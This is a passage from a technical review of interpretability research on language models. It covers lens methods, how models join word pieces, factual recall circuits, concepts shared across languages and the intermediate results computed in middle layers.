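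- Persistence is how often the lens's top token stays the same across nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions. It is near the shuffled level early on, peaks in the middle and falls back towards that level at the end.
- Dimensionality is the share of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture most of the variation among the J-lens vectors. It starts small, rises sharply at the first boundary and rises again, by less, at the second.

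In some other models the transitions are more gradual, and measuring only a subset of the layers makes them look sharper than they are.

In both schemes, the early layers do little towards predicting the next token, and the final layers are closely tied to the output. Lad and colleagues place the start of preparation for the output about halfway through the layers, while Gurnee and colleagues place it in roughly the last tenth. Some of this difference may come from the measurements, because Lad and colleagues tracked the distance between the logit lens's whole distribution and the final one, which can shrink long before the right token becomes the most probable. The models also differ greatly in size.

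The early boundary may partly be an artefact of the lens. The dimensionality statistic depends only on the lens vectors, not on the activations being read. If those vectors occupy a small part of the space, the lens can barely tell tokens apart, whatever the layer represents, and the other three statistics would probably be low too. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the J-lens favours directions along which a small change grows from layer to layer, stays roughly constant across positions and has a consistent effect across contexts. The lens may therefore miss information that matters at one position for only two or three layers, such as the first half of a split word.

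Some evidence for a change in this region comes from methods other than the lens. Gurnee and colleagues found a change near 38% using inputs blended from two country names. *Transformer Stages*, a course summary by Kowshik and Loftus (2024), describes work by Emily Cheng and colleagues, who estimated how many dimensions the activations vary along. In five models, the estimate peaked in the middle layers, where surface features of the text became harder to recover and meaning and syntax became easier to recover. The peak was absent in untrained models and on random text. So something probably changes, but these results don't show whether the early layers lack content that a model could put into words.

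### Joining word pieces

A tokeniser might split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the last piece is the first position where the model can represent the whole word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for whole-word representations at that position, mainly in the 32-layer Llama2-7B.

The experiment used 10,000 English words of two to four tokens, and nonwords made by shuffling the tokens while keeping typical beginnings and endings in place. A simple classifier separated words from nonwords by comparing the activation at the last token with its nearest neighbours among labelled examples. Its accuracy was near chance in the first layers, rose quickly between layers 2 and 6, and reached 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last token, its accuracy was only 61%, which makes it unlikely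 that the classifier was only detecting tokens that often occur together.

Next, they split words that have their own token into pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". By layer 15, in more than 80% of cases, the activation at the last piece was closer to the embedding of the original word than to any other embedding. With typos instead of clean splits, the figure was about 40%.

Words that always take several tokens have no embedding to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last piece's activation into a new prompt, in place of a token's embedding, and prompted the model to repeat the word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, it wrote out the full word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. Those layers are about a fifth of the way through Llama2-7B, and their activations already contain something the model can express in words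 when it is inserted at the input. This favours the view that the J-lens misses early content, although Sonnet 4.5 may differ and the inserted vector passes through the early layers a second time.

Kaplan and colleagues call the set of words a model can recover in this way its inner lexicon. Their method did not recover 22.6% of the multi-token words at any layer, so the lexicon, or at least the method, is incomplete.

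They propose that attention first gathers the pieces and the MLPs then retrieve the word. The last piece attends strongly to the previous piece in the first two or three layers, and this attention then drops by up to 90%. MLP outputs match the whole word a few layers before the residual stream does. When the researchers removed only those outputs, which came from about 5% of layers for each word, recovery of split words such as "eat" plus "ing" fell from 85% to 18%. Removing random MLP outputs had almost no effect. The same test on split country names lowered accuracy on their capitals from 88% to 41%, while random removals lowered it to 74%, so the model needs the assembled word for later processing.

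Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separate the two steps more cleanly. They also split single-token words, and measure success by how closely the activation at the last piece, two layers before the end, matches that of the intact word. In Llama2-7B, "po" plus "or" gives a good match to "poor", but "err" plus "or" gives a poor match to "error". The last piece is the same in both, so any difference must come through attention. Copying one second-layer attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run moved the result 53% of the way to "poor". The same patch on ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat" had about an eighth of the effect.

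To test the MLP, they used pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" plus "lder" and "fo" plus "od". Here patching the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, and patching the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. So attention brings a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. Three attention heads carried most of the signal. (Lad and colleagues had found a similar head in Pythia 2.8B that moves information to the last token of four-token words, and Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, could explain part of this attention in GPT-2 from the first layer's weights alone.)

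Longer words take a few more layers to assemble. Two-token words were 80% of the way to a whole-word representation by the third layer, and six-token words by the seventh. In the longer words, the middle tokens relayed information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Both steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested. They took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that models of the second kind need more layers because they must first identify the preceding token.

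They also argue that the model doesn't look words up one by one in a lexicon. When they scaled the MLP's output up or down, the match to the intact word changed smoothly, with no threshold. This doesn't seem to rule out a lookup, because a lookup also produces a vector, and adding more or less of it would change the match smoothly too. Scaling the MLP's input would be a better test. In any case, Kaplan and colleagues already describe their lexicon as soft, with several vectors and layers contributing to one word.

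Models sometimes fail to join tokens into a word. Llama2-7B handles "ad" plus "vanced" well and continues with words like "technology". After "advance" plus "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word such as "draft" or "diet". A linear probe on the third layer's output can largely predict which splits will fail. It separated the best fifth of splits from the worst with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method only works for words that also exist as single tokens, which excludes rare words, technical terms and most names, where joining matters most.

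### Token erasure

Once a model has combined the tokens of a word or name, the individual tokens become harder to recover from the activation at the last one. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to recover the current token and the three before it from a single activation. On most tokens, the probes could still do this well past the early layers. At the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy for both the current and previous tokens dropped sharply within the early layers. This drop did not occur at earlier tokens of a name.

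"Erasure" is a slightly misleading word for this because the information isn't gone. The result of Nikolaou and colleagues, that different prompts give different vectors, still holds. Feucht and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary text, and the tokens may be encoded differently at the end of a name. Their experiment shows that the usual linear code for token identity disappears there. The first token also remains readable at its own position, so later layers can still use attention to fetch it, for instance to copy out a name.

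Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score and used it to search text for sequences that a model treats as units. In five hundred Wikipedia articles, they found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. The share was only 5% for Llama-3-8b, whose tokeniser has a vocabulary four times as large. Many of the other sequences were longer expressions, such as "thank you for your understanding". The method found under 2% of the multi-token words in the text, so it is a poor way to list a model's vocabulary, even if the underlying effect is clear.

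### Recalling a fact

To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to recall a fact about a person from his name. "Jordan" alone could refer to a country or a river, and "Michael" could refer to many people. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised account in which an attention head first copies a "Michael" feature to the position of "Jordan". An MLP there responds to the combination and adds what the model has learned about the player, including "basketball". Another attention head then moves "basketball" to the last position, "of", where the model predicts the next token.

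Much of the evidence comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). For each of two models, the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, they used about 1,200 prompts of this kind that the model completed correctly.

To test the second step, enrichment, they applied the logit lens to the activation at the last token of the name and took the top 50 tokens. They then measured the share of these tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the person or thing, leaving out common words. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the share at other positions. The average of the name's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL gave a share of only 4.1%. Cancelling ten consecutive early MLPs at the name's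 last token reduced the share by about 88%, whereas cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%. Enrichment depends only on the text up to the name, not on later words such as "plays the sport of", so it can't be specific to the question.

Geva and colleagues then blocked the last position from attending to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the name in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. So the last position first receives the relation, here "plays the sport of", and then the information about Jordan.

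The last step involves selecting information as well as copying it. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's output to the last position had the final answer as its top token. In those cases, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average at the name's position, so attention had picked it out from many other associations. Giving the attention layers an early, unenriched version of the name made this kind of extraction up to 50% less frequent. Some of the knowledge also seems to be in the attention weights, since a single head's weights mapped one of the name's tokens to the answer in about 30% of the extractions.

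Geva and colleagues describe the last position as querying the name for the right attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8b. The final vector is a sum, so they could measure how much each head added to each token's score by multiplying the head's output by the unembedding. Some heads attend to the name and add facts about it regardless of the question. For example, one raises the score of "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads attend to the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as a range of sports, almost regardless of the name. A third group does both, and MLPs also raise the scores of answers of the right type.

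As an invented example, suppose the name heads add 2 each to "basketball" and "NBA", and the relation heads add 1.5 each to "basketball", "tennis" and "football". "Basketball" then has the highest total, 3.5, although each group of heads raised other words just as much. "NBA" gets 2 and the other two sports get 1.5. This also explains why wrong but related words often rank just below the answer. Chughtai and colleagues have preliminary evidence that relation heads depend more on the name in larger models, so the two groups' roles may be less separate there.

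### Where the account fails

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the recall tests on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with up to 14 billion parameters. In one test, they added noise to the name's embeddings, which usually makes the model answer wrongly, then restored the original output of one attention layer or MLP at the name's last token. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLPs did the most to recover the correct answer, as expected. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models derived from them, restoring early attention also helped a lot, most clearly in the smaller ones.

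A second test suggested the opposite. Choe and colleagues restored the activation at the name but left one component noisy in the layers where the effects were most concentrated. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, leaving the MLPs noisy removed 84% of the benefit of restoration, while leaving attention noisy removed only 8%. They attribute attention's small effect to information reaching the position by other routes. In a third test, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the name's last token. Blocking early attention in this way sharply reduced the number of related words that Qwen produced, and they conclude that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention layers.

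The experiments don't establish this, because early attention also carries "Michael" to "Jordan". If that step fails, the MLPs receive the wrong input and retrieve the wrong facts, even if they store the right ones. Blocking attention therefore can't show whether early attention stores facts or only assembles the names needed to look them up. A control with single-token names would help, because they need no assembly. The model families do still differ, but Choe and colleagues don't know whether the cause is the tokeniser or the architecture. Results also vary within families. LLaMA-3.2-3B relied on early attention in the third test, and one DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. Anyone who wants to edit a fact by changing early MLP weights should first check that the method suits the model.

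The account also barely covers answers that take several tokens. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the first token of such an answer needs more layers than the rest. This is plausible if the model has to recall the fact only once and the first token then helps determine the others.

Diffusion language models fill in masked positions instead of writing from left to right, and they can attend in both directions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested one such model on 194 facts by restoring activations either at the name or at the masked position where the answer belongs. Through roughly the first 24 layers, only restoring the name had much effect. Close to the end of the network, the effect moved to the masked position within about four layers. Keeping a fact at the name until it is used therefore doesn't depend on reading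 from left to right.

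## Concepts shared across languages

A user can ask a model for the opposite of "small" in English or of 小 in Chinese. The two words share no tokens, and neither do the answers, "large" and 大. If the model uses the same features to get from question to answer in both languages, it must have a representation that isn't tied to the words it reads or writes. English prompts alone can't show this as clearly, because a feature that seems to represent smallness might only represent the word "small". Anthropic describes the alternative to shared features as a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" running in parallel.

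### The antonym circuit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The attribution graphs for the three prompts had the same overall structure. Some features represent smallness, others represent the request for an antonym, and together they activate features that promote words for "large" in many languages. Separate features track the language of the text, for instance by responding to an opening quotation mark in French, and help select the word in that language.

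Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to stay in all three graphs after pruning. The antonym features also seem to act by changing where attention goes, an effect the graphs can't show.

The researchers then replaced each part of the computation in turn:

| Part | Features replaced | New features | Answer |
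|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Antonym", in the middle layers at the last position | "Synonym", from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | "Small", in early layers at that word | "Hot", from an English prompt | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Language features, in the first few layers at the last position | Those of another language | An antonym of "small" in the new language |

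*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that the answer changed from "large" to "little" in the English version of the first experiment. The French and Chinese versions are more informative, because features taken from an English prompt would not work in a circuit that handled only French. The synonym features had to be set to six times their natural activation, which is a reason for caution, but they started to work at about four times in all three languages. They therefore seem to work about as well in the French and Chinese circuits as in the English one.

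This is still one word pair, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For a broader test, they ran the model on paragraphs and their French and Chinese translations, then divided the number of features active on both versions by the number active on either. (If each version activates 60 features and 40 are the same, there are 80 distinct features, so the overlap is 40/80, or 0.5.) Compared with unrelated paragraphs, translations shared many features in the middle layers and few in the first and last layers. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

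However, a feature shared across languages does not necessarily represent a shared concept. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features that were active in at least four of six languages just before a model's answer. Many responded to the punctuation before a numerical answer or to the start of a reasoning step. Lindsey and colleagues' comparison with unrelated paragraphs should remove some of the effect of such features from their measure, since those paragraphs also contain punctuation.

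### Shared grammar

Languages mark number, gender and tense in very different ways, so grammar is a harder case than simple adjectives. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. They trained a linear probe on middle-layer activations for each combination of language and grammatical concept. They also trained an SAE on the same layer, estimated how much each of its features contributed to each probe, and compared the 32 most influential features across languages.

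Up to half of these features were the same. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender. The overlap was similar in Llama and Aya, so a model doesn't seem to need balanced training data to develop shared grammatical features.

Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every feature that was among the top 32 in at least two languages. The Llama probes' average performance fell to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. The second result matters more, because the first definition of multilingual also includes features shared by just French and Spanish.

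They also tested whether the model itself uses such features by changing one at a time while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and usually left other grammatical properties alone, but it didn't work for every concept. They had to tune the strength of the change for each concept and language, and some outputs were nonsense. The SAE was also trained mostly on English text. It reconstructed activations from other languages well, but it may still lack features for distinctions that English doesn't make, which would make the languages appear to share more than they do.

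How much languages share also depends on whether they need the same computation. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) gave six models prompts that require the present-tense form of a verb after a pronoun. They ran each prompt with two different pronouns and copied the output of one attention head at a time from one run into the other. They used the results to map the heads that affect the verb's ending in each of 29 languages.

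The maps were most alike among the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject. The maps for four languages whose verbs don't change were less similar to these. English was in between, and closer to the first group in the third person singular ("she walks"), where its verbs do change. These results cover only correct conjugation in a rigid template, because Gidi and colleagues left out prompts that the models got wrong and verbs whose forms differed in more than the last token.

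### Is the common format English?

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) started this dispute in *Do Llamas Work in English?* by applying the logit lens to Llama-2 during simple tasks such as translating a word. In the middle layers, the English word became probable before the word in the output language did, even when the task involved no English. Wendler and colleagues suggested that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages. Other researchers have since argued that the model's internal format for concepts is more or less English, or that it doesn't belong to any language.

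*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) argues that multilingual models process other languages through English. The researchers had four models write sentences in other languages and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the models' layers. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which had the most multilingual training of the four. English equivalents appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for function words. For example, as Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat, its layers showed "water" and "lake" but no English word for "du".

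The researchers also steered the models towards topics such as animals. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the output language. If the models represented concepts in a language-neutral format, both should work about equally well. But the models have read far more English, so an English vector may be a less noisy estimate of a language-neutral concept. If so, its advantage should shrink when researchers compute the vectors from more than the dataset's ten sentences per word.

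The case for neutral concepts comes from Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, who used activation patching. As Llama 2 7B translated "lemon" from French into Chinese, they replaced the activation at the last position with one from a run translating "book" from German into Italian. The result depended on the layer:

- Up to layer 11, the model still answered with the Chinese word for "lemon".
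- From layer 12 to 16, it answered with the Italian word for "lemon".
- In later layers, it answered with the Italian word for "book".

The model therefore settles the output language before the concept, and each can change without the other. This would still be possible if the model represented "book in German" as a single unit and had a separate routine for each pair of languages. To test that, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over five input languages and inserted the average at the word to be translated. If the activation for a concept is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_i$, the average is

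$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_C + z_i) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i$$

Averaging activations for the same concept across languages leaves the concept intact. The model gave the right Chinese word a higher probability when it used this average than when it used an activation from a single language. If concept and language were entangled, the model should have been unable to translate the average. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages didn't help, so the benefit came from mixing languages. The result also held in several other models, including Aya 23 8B.

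This is good evidence against separate representations for each input language, but the shared representation could still be English. Although none of the five input languages was English, averaging the representations would have worked just as well if the early layers had converted all five words into the English "book".

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared models with different training data. They ran Llama-3, which was trained mostly on English, on Chinese text. From layer 17 until just before the end, the logit lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the model was reading English.

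BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, showed no clear dominant language. Its activations were still more similar for English and Chinese translations than for unrelated sentences, so a shared format doesn't require a dominant language. The bias toward one language seems to come from the training data. Consistent with this, *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, a 2026 comparison on reasoning tasks, found that a model trained for Japanese reasoning showed mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers on.

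Lindsey and colleagues found a bias towards English without using a lens. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words than to their equivalents in other languages. Output in those languages depends more on additional features that are specific to one word in one language. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output of an otherwise multilingual representation.

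### English labels on a Chinese answer

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the antonym question in Chinese with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer 大. When the researchers swapped the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed from 大 to 长, the Chinese word for "long". The lens also showed "Chinese", but a label like this doesn't always control the output language. In another test, swapping "Spanish" for "French" left Spanish continuations in Spanish.

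The swap shows that the Chinese answer depends on directions that the lens labels in English. These labels are weak evidence for Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that the model in some sense thinks in English, because the language of a label can depend on the text used to fit the lens. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted one J-lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same activations. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English-fitted lens gave "London" and the Chinese-fitted lens gave 伦敦, the Chinese name for London. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses disagreed about the top token on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1% to 10%.

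The J-lens is an average over contexts, so a concept that leads to "London" in English text and 伦敦 in Chinese text should get a label in the language of the text used to fit the lens. To compare the lenses by more than their labels, He and colleagues decomposed the rows of the unembedding into shared features. When the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens, the same feature contributed most to both in 44% of cases on Qwen3.5-9B and about 60% on Ministral.

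Gurnee and colleagues fitted their lens on text resembling pretraining data, which is probably mostly English, so repeating the swap with a lens fitted on Chinese text would be a useful check. If swapping the vectors for 大 and 长 changed an English answer from "big" to "long", there would be little reason to call the directions English.

Other methods also give conflicting results. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) found that the logit lens assigned much more probability to English than a method that compares an activation with clusters of activations from each language. The tuned lens also favoured the language of the task. None of these methods is neutral, because both lenses are tied to the model's output and the clusters come from activations on text in each language. However, when Bayazit and colleagues used the same method on all three models,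 English competed more strongly in Llama-2 than in the more multilingual Aya-23 and Apertus, which again points to the influence of training data.

A better test would use distinctions that English doesn't make. French separates "savoir" from "connaître", and Chinese makes roughly the same distinction between 知道 and 认识, but English uses "know" for both. If the meaning passes through the English word, a model translating from French to Chinese should often lose the difference. If the concepts are neutral, the model should handle this distinction as well as it handles ones that English also makes. If they are biased, it would keep the difference but represent it less reliably. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they used only simple concepts, not ones like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

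Researchers could also remove the English-specific part of a model's representations while it translates between two other languages, and compare the effect with that of removing an equally large part specific to an unrelated language. The evidence so far best fits shared concepts biased towards the main training language. Literal translation into English would not explain the results for BLOOM, and completely neutral concepts would not explain why Baichuan-2 leans towards Chinese.

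### Code, arithmetic and images

Wu and colleagues' semantic hub hypothesis extends this idea beyond languages. They propose that a model maps different kinds of input into one space, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together, and converts the result into the required form near the end of its processing. The name comes from a neuroscience theory about a hub in the brain's anterior temporal lobe.

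In Llama-3, "5+3" and "five plus three" produced similar activations, partly because numerals and number words already have similar embeddings. "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six", which has the same value, than to expressions with other values. This may be partly because sums with the same total tend to contain numbers of similar size. When the model processed code, its middle layers often showed ordinary English words for what came next, regardless of the programming language's syntax.

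Wu and colleagues found similar effects in LLaVA, which takes images, and SALMONN, which takes audio. Representations in the models' middle layers were often closest to English words related to the input. A lens can only match an image to words, because the vocabulary has no tokens for images, so the similarity between matching inputs, such as an image and its caption, is better evidence of a shared space. Some sharing is unsurprising, since developers usually build such models on top of a text model. But interventions with English directions changed what the models produced from other kinds of input, which shows that the shared space affects the output.

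### Processing specific to one language

Some knowledge seems to stay tied to the language in which the model learned it. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions better in the original language than in English translation, for every language tested. Llama and Mistral models mostly did too, though not in Arabic. If all facts were equally available through a shared format, the language of the question should matter little. However, translation errors could also explain part of the gap.

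Neurons can also be specific to a language. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found little overlap between the neurons most selective for different languages in SeaLLMs3 7B. The selection method favours this result, but Indonesian and Malay still shared many neurons, and Chinese and Japanese, which share characters, had some overlap. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) likewise found a core of parameters that matter for all languages and others that matter mainly for one, with more overlap between English and French than between either and Chinese.

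Languages can also stay separate through most of a model. In OLMo-2, Bayazit and colleagues' cluster method confidently assigned activations to a single language at nearly every layer. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, this confidence dropped sharply near the start and recovered later. Clear language clusters don't rule out shared concepts, because an activation can contain both a concept part and a strong language part.

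How much a model shares features across languages matters for safety training. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that shared features would help explain why training a model against toxic replies in one language also reduces them in others. There is less reason to expect this transfer when the relevant features are specific to one language.

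## How middle layers pass on intermediate results

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs a spider has. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" at every token position, and the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

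They used the swap formula from earlier:

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $c$ holds the amounts of the two concepts, and $\sigma$ swaps them. In a toy model, the first number in $h$ is the amount of "spider" and the second is the amount of "ant". The third carries information about the spider along a direction that the lens misses. The later layers use the sum of the first and third numbers as the score for "8", and the second number as the score for "6".

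- If $h = (3, 0, 1)$, "8" scores 4 and "6" scores 0. Here $c = (3, 0)$ and $\sigma(c) - c = (-3, 3)$, so the swap gives $(0, 3, 1)$. Now "8" scores 1 and "6" scores 3, and the answer changes.
- If $h = (1, 0, 2)$, "8" scores 3 and "6" scores 0. The swap gives $(0, 1, 2)$, and "8" still leads by 2 to 1. Doubling the change gives $(-1, 2, 2)$, and "6" leads by 2 to 1.

In the second case the model does use the concept, but the swap reaches too little of it.

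For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the intermediate result in 50 two-step prompts like this one with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer matching the new intermediate result became the model's most probable next token. This happened on 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

An intermediate result can also be a decision. In one experiment, the model read a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, followed by a statement that the latest outcome had made it happy or, in a second version, sad. The model then had to consider whether to repeat or switch, and reply with one letter. Both strategies were named in the prompt, but at its final full stop the lens showed mainly words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these directions between the two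 versions reversed the choice in both. Nanda found this example especially convincing because he could see no other good reason for the model to represent the choice of strategy at a full stop.

### Ruling out a disguised answer

Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping intermediate results with swapping answers directly at different layers of Sonnet 4.5. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the animal swap doesn't work only because the animals' vectors overlap with those of the answers, since a direct swap of "8" and "6" should then start to work at the same depth.

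This comparison also counts against a subtler alternative that Nanda considered. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could activate a general "Frenchness" direction and a "capital city" direction in parallel. Their sum might lie close to "Paris" without the model first identifying France. Swapping France and swapping Paris should then be about equally effective at any given layer, but in Sonnet 4.5 they weren't.

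Arithmetic gives cleaner evidence, because the same number can be an intermediate at different steps. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly answered with 49. At the last position, 21 ranked first in the lens at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. They then changed one value at one layer at a time, using differences between average activations instead of lens vectors. Changing 21 altered the answer only at around 71% depth, and changing 42 did so only at around 79%.

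Researchers swapped the number 63 into two different steps of Sonnet 4.5's calculation of 21 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 changed the answer to 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The vector for 63 can't have contained both answers, so the later layers must have computed with it. The lens also showed "doubled" on this prompt, and replacing that with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

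### The J-space and the remainder

These swaps show that the J-lens directions matter, but other directions for the same concept might matter just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the activations over prompts that implied the same concept through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each vector into a J-space component, made of up to 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the vector's variance.

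The researchers ran a similar test on verbal report. The model had to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it in one word. If it was about to say "Soccer", swapping the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made it say "Rugby". They then repeated the test with vectors built from prompts of the form "Tell me about" followed by the concept. They split each of these vectors into a J-space component, which accounted for 6% to 7% of it, and a remainder. They scaled every change to the same size so that the split did not put the remainder at a disadvantage.

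| What the researchers swapped | Two-step answer follows the swap | New word among the top five reports |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% | 88% |
| J-space component | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% | 0% |

For the last row, they held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values throughout the run. This removed most of the remainder's effect, so the remainder had probably worked by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

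Holding the J-space component fixed also keeps the original concept there, so a swap of the remainder has to overcome it. But swapping the J-space component alone similarly leaves the original remainder in place, and that swap still succeeded on 61% of prompts. The J-space component therefore seems to determine the answer in most of these cases.

The lens selects directions by their effect on the words the model outputs, so the verbal report result is less surprising. The two-step result is stronger, because a direction selected for promoting the word "spider" need not also control the model's answer about the number of legs.

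In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations. They added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" while the model read the user's message, and the model named the word in most trials. It didn't say the word before the point in its reply where it had to name the thought, so the vectors don't simply force the model to say a word.

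### One swap, many readers

If later circuits all read a concept from the same place, replacing its representation there should change the answers to many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's representation of France with that of China in prompts such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". The same replacement made the model answer with China's capital, language and continent.

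They repeated this for countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and twelve swaps per question. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Results differed widely between categories. At normal strength, the swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, some for months, few for animals, and none for number words.

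The best predictor of a swap's success was how strongly the original concept's lens vector was present in the activation beforehand, measured by cosine similarity. This similarity was highest for countries and lowest for numbers. Most failures looked like the second case in the toy model. The original answer stayed on top, but the new one often moved up the ranking, and a stronger swap sometimes moved it to first place.

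For numbers, Gurnee and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words. Their arithmetic example slightly favours the first, because swapping the computed values 21 and 42 worked, but swapping the given numbers 17 and 4 had essentially no effect. The first addition therefore seems to happen outside the J-space. The same can't be true of everything written in the prompt, because "France" is a counterexample.

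Other swaps fail because the intermediate's name has more than one token. Gurnee and colleagues tested 112 further swaps, some with single-token names and some with longer ones, and the J-lens did much worse on the longer names. The template lens, which has one vector for each whole word, did about equally well on both. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a shared representation of the concept.

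A successful swap can also change more than intended. One swap in *JLence* changed the model's answer for the capital of Germany as well as that of France. Testing many questions about one country doesn't reveal this, so researchers also have to check that answers about other countries stay the same.

### How much the J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many J-lens vectors are active at once by reconstructing activations from a growing number of them, until adding another vector improved the reconstruction less than adding a random direction would. In Sonnet 4.5, the typical number was near zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 in the middle layers. These vectors explained at most 10% more of the activation's variance than the same number of random directions did.

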